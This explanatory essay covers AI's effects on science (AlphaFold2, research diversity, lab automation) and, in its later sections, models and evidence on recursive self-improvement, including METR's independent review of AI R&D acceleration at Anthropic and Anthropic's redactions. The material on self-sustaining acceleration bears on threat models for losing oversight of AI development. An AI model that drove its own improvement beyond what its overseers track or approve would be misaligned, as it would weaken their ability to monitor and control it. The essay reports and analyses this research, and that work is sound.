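AlphaFold2 is the clearest case in biology of AI taking over a difficult task. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often with close to experimental accuracy. In July 2021, researchers got free access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions.

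Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, expected that AlphaFold's predictions might lead laboratories to run fewer experiments to find protein structures, but the number barely changed. Researchers instead used the predictions to make those experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the data are much easier to interpret when a scientist starts from a similar structure. For proteins with no known relative, the share of experiments that used this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the study period, more than half of those that reported their starting structure had used an AlphaFold prediction.

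Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold2's effect on other research by comparing proteins that had no experimental structure before it with proteins that already had one. AlphaFold2 added much new information only about the first group. The number of papers on those proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* describes one beneficiary, a group that had identified a protein important for zebrafish reproduction but lacked the expertise to study its structure.

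Early drug testing showed no similar rise. Hill and Stein counted published experiments that test whether a possible drug affects a given protein, and found no clear shift in three years towards proteins whose shapes had been newly predicted. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many tests secret. But the result is what one would expect if biologists need to learn much more than a protein's shape before they can make a drug for it.

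AlphaFold2 also depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent about 50 years solving. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes progress on protein structures to more computing power, better algorithms and much more data, each of which made the others more useful. Without those structures, a more intelligent system might have done much worse, which is an example of Amodei's second factor.

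### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If AI works best where data are plentiful, it could draw researchers away from less explored subjects. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Hao and co-authors of 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6 per cent fall in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent fall in engagement between scientists.

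The fall in the range of topics is small, and the gains for individual scientists don't show that AI made them three times as productive. Ambitious scientists with large groups may be more likely to adopt new tools, and they would have published more anyway. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) notes that the papers in the study go back to 1980, so most of them appeared before chatbots existed. The study is mainly about older kinds of machine learning, which need large datasets. Chatbots might narrow research for a different reason, which is that using several of them might add little variety. The same paper cites another study, which found that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics.

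Some evidence points the other way. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) measures how often papers introduce a new term that later papers reuse. It estimates a probability of about 5 per cent for papers that use neither AI nor supercomputers, 7 to 8 per cent for those that use one, and 16 per cent for those that use both. This is also only a correlation, and funding could explain part of it, since well-funded laboratories have better access to supercomputers.

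Researchers disagree about AlphaFold2 as well. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with proteins that it predicts poorly. For proteins whose predictions were usable throughout, laboratories published 41 per cent more experimental structures than they otherwise would have. Almost all of the additional structures were of proteins that already had one. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and entirely new kinds of fold became rarer. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of experimental structures barely changed, because laboratories could have moved their effort from one set of proteins to another.

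However, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 appeared. They measured the field-wide trend, while Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with each other, so the two results don't contradict each other. The effect probably also differs by subject. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect different returns in biology, which has plenty of data, and in physics, which has few unexplained observations.

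If AI narrows the range of research, it could create a future bottleneck. Experiments that reveal new kinds of protein structure provide valuable training data for the next prediction system, but the laboratory that pays for them gets only part of that benefit. Mohnen and Gans warn that scientists could therefore collect more data without filling the gaps in their knowledge.

### Ways round the bottlenecks

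Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed, but a clever researcher can sometimes avoid them. Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around them. It could replace experiments with simulations, use robots to run experiments, or design experiments that take less time.

Prediction can replace some experiments. With AlphaFold2, a biologist who needs only the approximate shape of a protein no longer has to wait years for it. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some other medicines, partly in favour of computer models. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the knowledge used to build it, and no existing model of the human body can predict a new drug's effects well enough to replace trials in people.

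Most experiments that robots have done are easy to repeat. In 2020, a team at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 chemistry experiments in eight days and found a mixture that produced hydrogen six times as fast as the starting recipe. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory over six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. In both projects, each experiment was small and quick, had a defined quantity to measure, and did not require waiting for an animal to age or a patient to relapse.

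Interpreting results can also be a bottleneck, because even when robots work quickly, people may still have to check what they made. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists who re-examined the data argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products, and that none was new.

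Better ideas can also make the slow steps smaller. Better drug candidates, for example, would need smaller trials, because the number of patients needed to detect a drug's benefit falls with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Researchers would still have to wait for slow outcomes, such as whether a treatment prevents dementia ten years later, unless they also found an early sign that reliably predicted those outcomes.

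Bazzichi and colleagues describe a model by Davidson and co-authors (2026) in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, as long as machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The same logic applies in the table from Jones's model, where the ceiling rises from 2.25 to 225 as machines take over 90 per cent of human tasks.

The software study contains some evidence of such a shift. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, and raised releases by 10 per cent. Agents, which came later, could also prepare whole sets of changes for review, and all the tools together raised releases by 30 per cent. So the benefit grew as AI took over more of the process, though it remained far smaller than the increase in code. To raise releases much further, AI would probably have to review code well enough that people no longer felt they had to check it themselves.

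## Whether AI research itself faces diminishing returns

If any field can escape diminishing returns, it should be AI research. It is the only field whose product can do the research, since a better AI system can write code and run experiments for its successor. The work also happens almost entirely on computers, without clinical trials or wind tunnel tests.

So far, AI research has faced diminishing returns. Researchers measure progress in AI software as *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a system of the same ability takes half as much computing power to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year and assumes that research effort, meaning staff and computing power together, has also tripled every year. On these figures, the same rate of progress took three times as much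 effort each year, so research productivity fell to about a third annually. In chip research, it took about ten years to halve.

With λ = 1, these rates imply a difficulty parameter β of 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. With constant effort, efficiency would rise about 12-fold in ten years instead of 59,000-fold.

AI companies have so far met the growing need for research effort by hiring people and buying chips. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI capabilities improve ever faster while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. For this to happen, AI's own contribution to research would have to grow faster than the problems get harder.

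### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues model this with two loops. In the first, the efficiency already reached affects how hard the next improvement is. Its strength is 1 − β in the idea production function. In the second, which they call the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Its strength is the product of two elasticities, one for each step. Progress accelerates by itself if

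(1 − β) + (elasticity of capability to efficiency) × (elasticity of progress to capability) > 1

Growth accelerates only if the core loop is stronger than β. Suppose β is 1, and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI capable enough to speed up research by 0.6 per cent. Because 0.6 is less than β, percentage growth slows, although less than it would without AI's help. If the same gain sped up research by 1.2 per cent, growth would accelerate.

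The elasticities can change, so an acceleration might be temporary. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model, it can at most halve the total cost. Some improvements are also limited because little inefficiency remains to remove. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

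AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement has worked best where something reliable, such as a proof checker, can check the result, and worst where a system judges its own work. It is easy to check whether a new method trains a model faster, but hard to check whether a research question is worthwhile.

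### Where the 15 and 9 per cent come from

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across models, a tenfold increase in training computing power goes with about 15 more points, or 6.5 points for each factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The condition then becomes

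gain in research effort per ECI point > 1/(r × 6.5)

Here r, the *return to research*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It equals λ/β when growth is steady. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1 and the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To meet it, a model that scores one point higher must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

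For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made software engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold.

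Both numbers are uncertain. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, assuming that effort still triples every year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the sixfold estimate, and the others appear in Cunningham and colleagues' review of the evidence.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
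|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent for each point would already be enough. The estimate of how fast effort is growing is also uncertain, because it uses total headcount rather than the number of researchers and leaves out the computing power that AI agents use for research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

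The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Its authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the ECI score they use is for a different model. METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. The fourfold gain also applies only to people's work, but research needs computing power too. If salaries are a third of research costs, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)), or 3 per cent per ECI point.

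But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would average 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Returns to research on other software

If AI systems did all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software could let twice as many of them run on the same chips. Research effort would then grow as fast as efficiency, and progress would accelerate if r were above 1.

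Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and at around 1 or higher for several other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. Eth and Davidson (2025) put it at roughly 1.2 for AI software, with a plausible range that extends well below and above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that software progress would not accelerate without AI's help. The estimates don't conflict with the 9 per cent figure, because they apply to a future in which AI does all the research, whereas the 9 per cent measures the help AI gives people now.

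Whether r is slightly above or below 1 makes little difference at first. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 7 per cent more when r is 0.8. After ten doublings, which raise efficiency about a thousandfold, the next doubling takes half as long as the first one did if r is 1.2, and twice as long if r is 0.8. AI could therefore produce a large advance even if progress slowed throughout.

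These estimates of r may also be too high for this purpose. In the past, AI researchers grew in number and also got more chips every year. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if research labour increases while the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI researchers use most of their computing power to test ideas. In 2024, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power went into the final training runs of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to share the chips needed to test them.

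Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. They used changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is well below 1, chips are a bottleneck.

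They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. In the first, thinking and computing power were good substitutes, so AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The second accounted for the fact that experiments at the scale of the newest models need more computing power every year. With that version, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0. This is lower than the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found between AI and human effort in software, and so implies an even stronger bottleneck.

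The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. A company whose chips grew at the average rate could therefore run between a sixth and a third fewer full-scale experiments each year than the year before. This matters a great deal unless small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model. Whitfill and Wu had poor data on both wages and research computing power. They also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

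Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that many of the improvements only help with a lot of computing power. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping soon after companies stopped buying chips. But researchers may have found improvements for large models because they were looking for them. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems might look for ways to make small training runs more effective.

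*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't settle this, because its model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey of the company's researchers that hints at how they value computing power and staff. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months, or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These answers suggest that agents are valuable and that researchers would rather lose staff than the same share of computing power. They don't show what would happen if the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold.

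### Whether breakthroughs use up ideas

In an October 2026 paper, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues argue that AI research uses up its ideas faster with each breakthrough. They studied the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead once it had fallen below that level for three years.

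The number of living ideas grew after two breakthroughs, the image recognition system AlexNet (2012) and the Transformer (2017), which is the design behind today's language models. Each time, the number approached a new ceiling and then fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. It has begun to bend downwards again since the arrival of large language models, but the researchers say they have too few years of data to be sure.

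They think a successful method attracts so many researchers that the field loses the variety from which the next method would come, which is a different explanation from fishing out. More than half of the researchers who changed subfields moved into AI, and a measure of how unevenly papers are spread across keywords rose by 27 per cent in the eight years after 2017. If they are right, researchers could avoid some of the decline by spreading out, though that might be hard for copies of a single AI system.

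However, counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas. A field may use fewer distinct terms because it has found a general method that replaces many special ones. The count also doesn't measure how much each idea improved AI. AI systems improved enormously during the steep fall after the Transformer, so a shrinking vocabulary evidently doesn't prevent rapid progress, at least for a while.

METR has more direct evidence on a small scale. It had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human experts need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing power, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This seems to fit the sceptical argument that easy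 discoveries run out, except that people could still find improvements that the agents could not. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and newer systems may get further.

### The index and the laboratories' own figures

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. By the relationship above, tenfold annual growth should add about 15 ECI points a year. Epoch AI estimated that the best models actually gained about 14 points a year.

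A steady rise in the index has therefore required exponential growth in inputs. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would at first still add about 10 points a year, but algorithms would then improve more slowly because research effort would not grow as fast. Whether 14 points a year is fast or slow depends on the scale, as it did with chess ratings. The 15 per cent test avoids this problem because it measures how much each point adds to research.

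Much of the evidence on automation comes from the laboratories themselves. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much faster research went, since Demirer and colleagues found that a 17-fold increase in code produced only 30 per cent more releases among the developers they studied.

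OpenAI's figures on whole tasks are more informative. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

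The cost of this help is also rising quickly. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. If research sped up because of this extra spending on agents, research productivity could still be falling.

OpenAI's agents succeeded less often at the longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported in late November 2026 that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

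### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It is met when AI capabilities improve at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed, judging it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed it.

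METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks, then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

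This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can outweigh falling returns, at least for a time. Algorithms previously added about 7 points a year, and chips and spending added about 9. If chips and spending still contributed as much, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast to double the total. Linch (2026) also argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research work.

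Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If labour is a third of research effort, even a real 12-fold gain would raise total effort only 2.3-fold (12^(1/3)). Either labour matters more than its share of costs suggests, or part of the acceleration came from something else.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. One explanation METR considered is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the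 public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress, but thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well. Salvaggio points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a claim of rapid progress could be valuable. According to Bot Mutiny,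 METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a doubling of the pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. AI might have given research effort a single large boost, which rising difficulty would gradually erode. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration also requires chips and staff to stay constant, and Anthropic's did not.

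Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the speed of progress can't settle the matter. His model is like that of an epidemic, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. An improvement in AI amplifies itself if

(share of the benefit that survives the development process) × (gain in research productivity)/(increase in difficulty) > 1

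Suppose an improvement could make research 15 per cent more productive but also makes further progress 10 per cent harder. If slow review and failed tests waste 40 per cent of the benefit, the ratio of productivity gain to added difficulty is 0.6 × 15/10 = 0.9, and the effect fades because the ratio is below 1. If better review reduces the waste to 20 per cent, the ratio is 1.2 and the effect grows. More chips or researchers would speed up progress in both cases without changing either ratio.

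Even when the result is above 1, the effect grows only as fast as companies can put improvements into new models. If that takes six months and the result is 1.2, the effect can grow by at most 20 per cent every six months, however fast the research becomes. The result can also fall back below 1 as a method approaches its limits, until researchers find a new method.

AI companies also learn from each other. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but across both companies each improvement leads to 1.1 more. METR studied only Anthropic, so its data can't show whether the figure for the whole industry is above 1.
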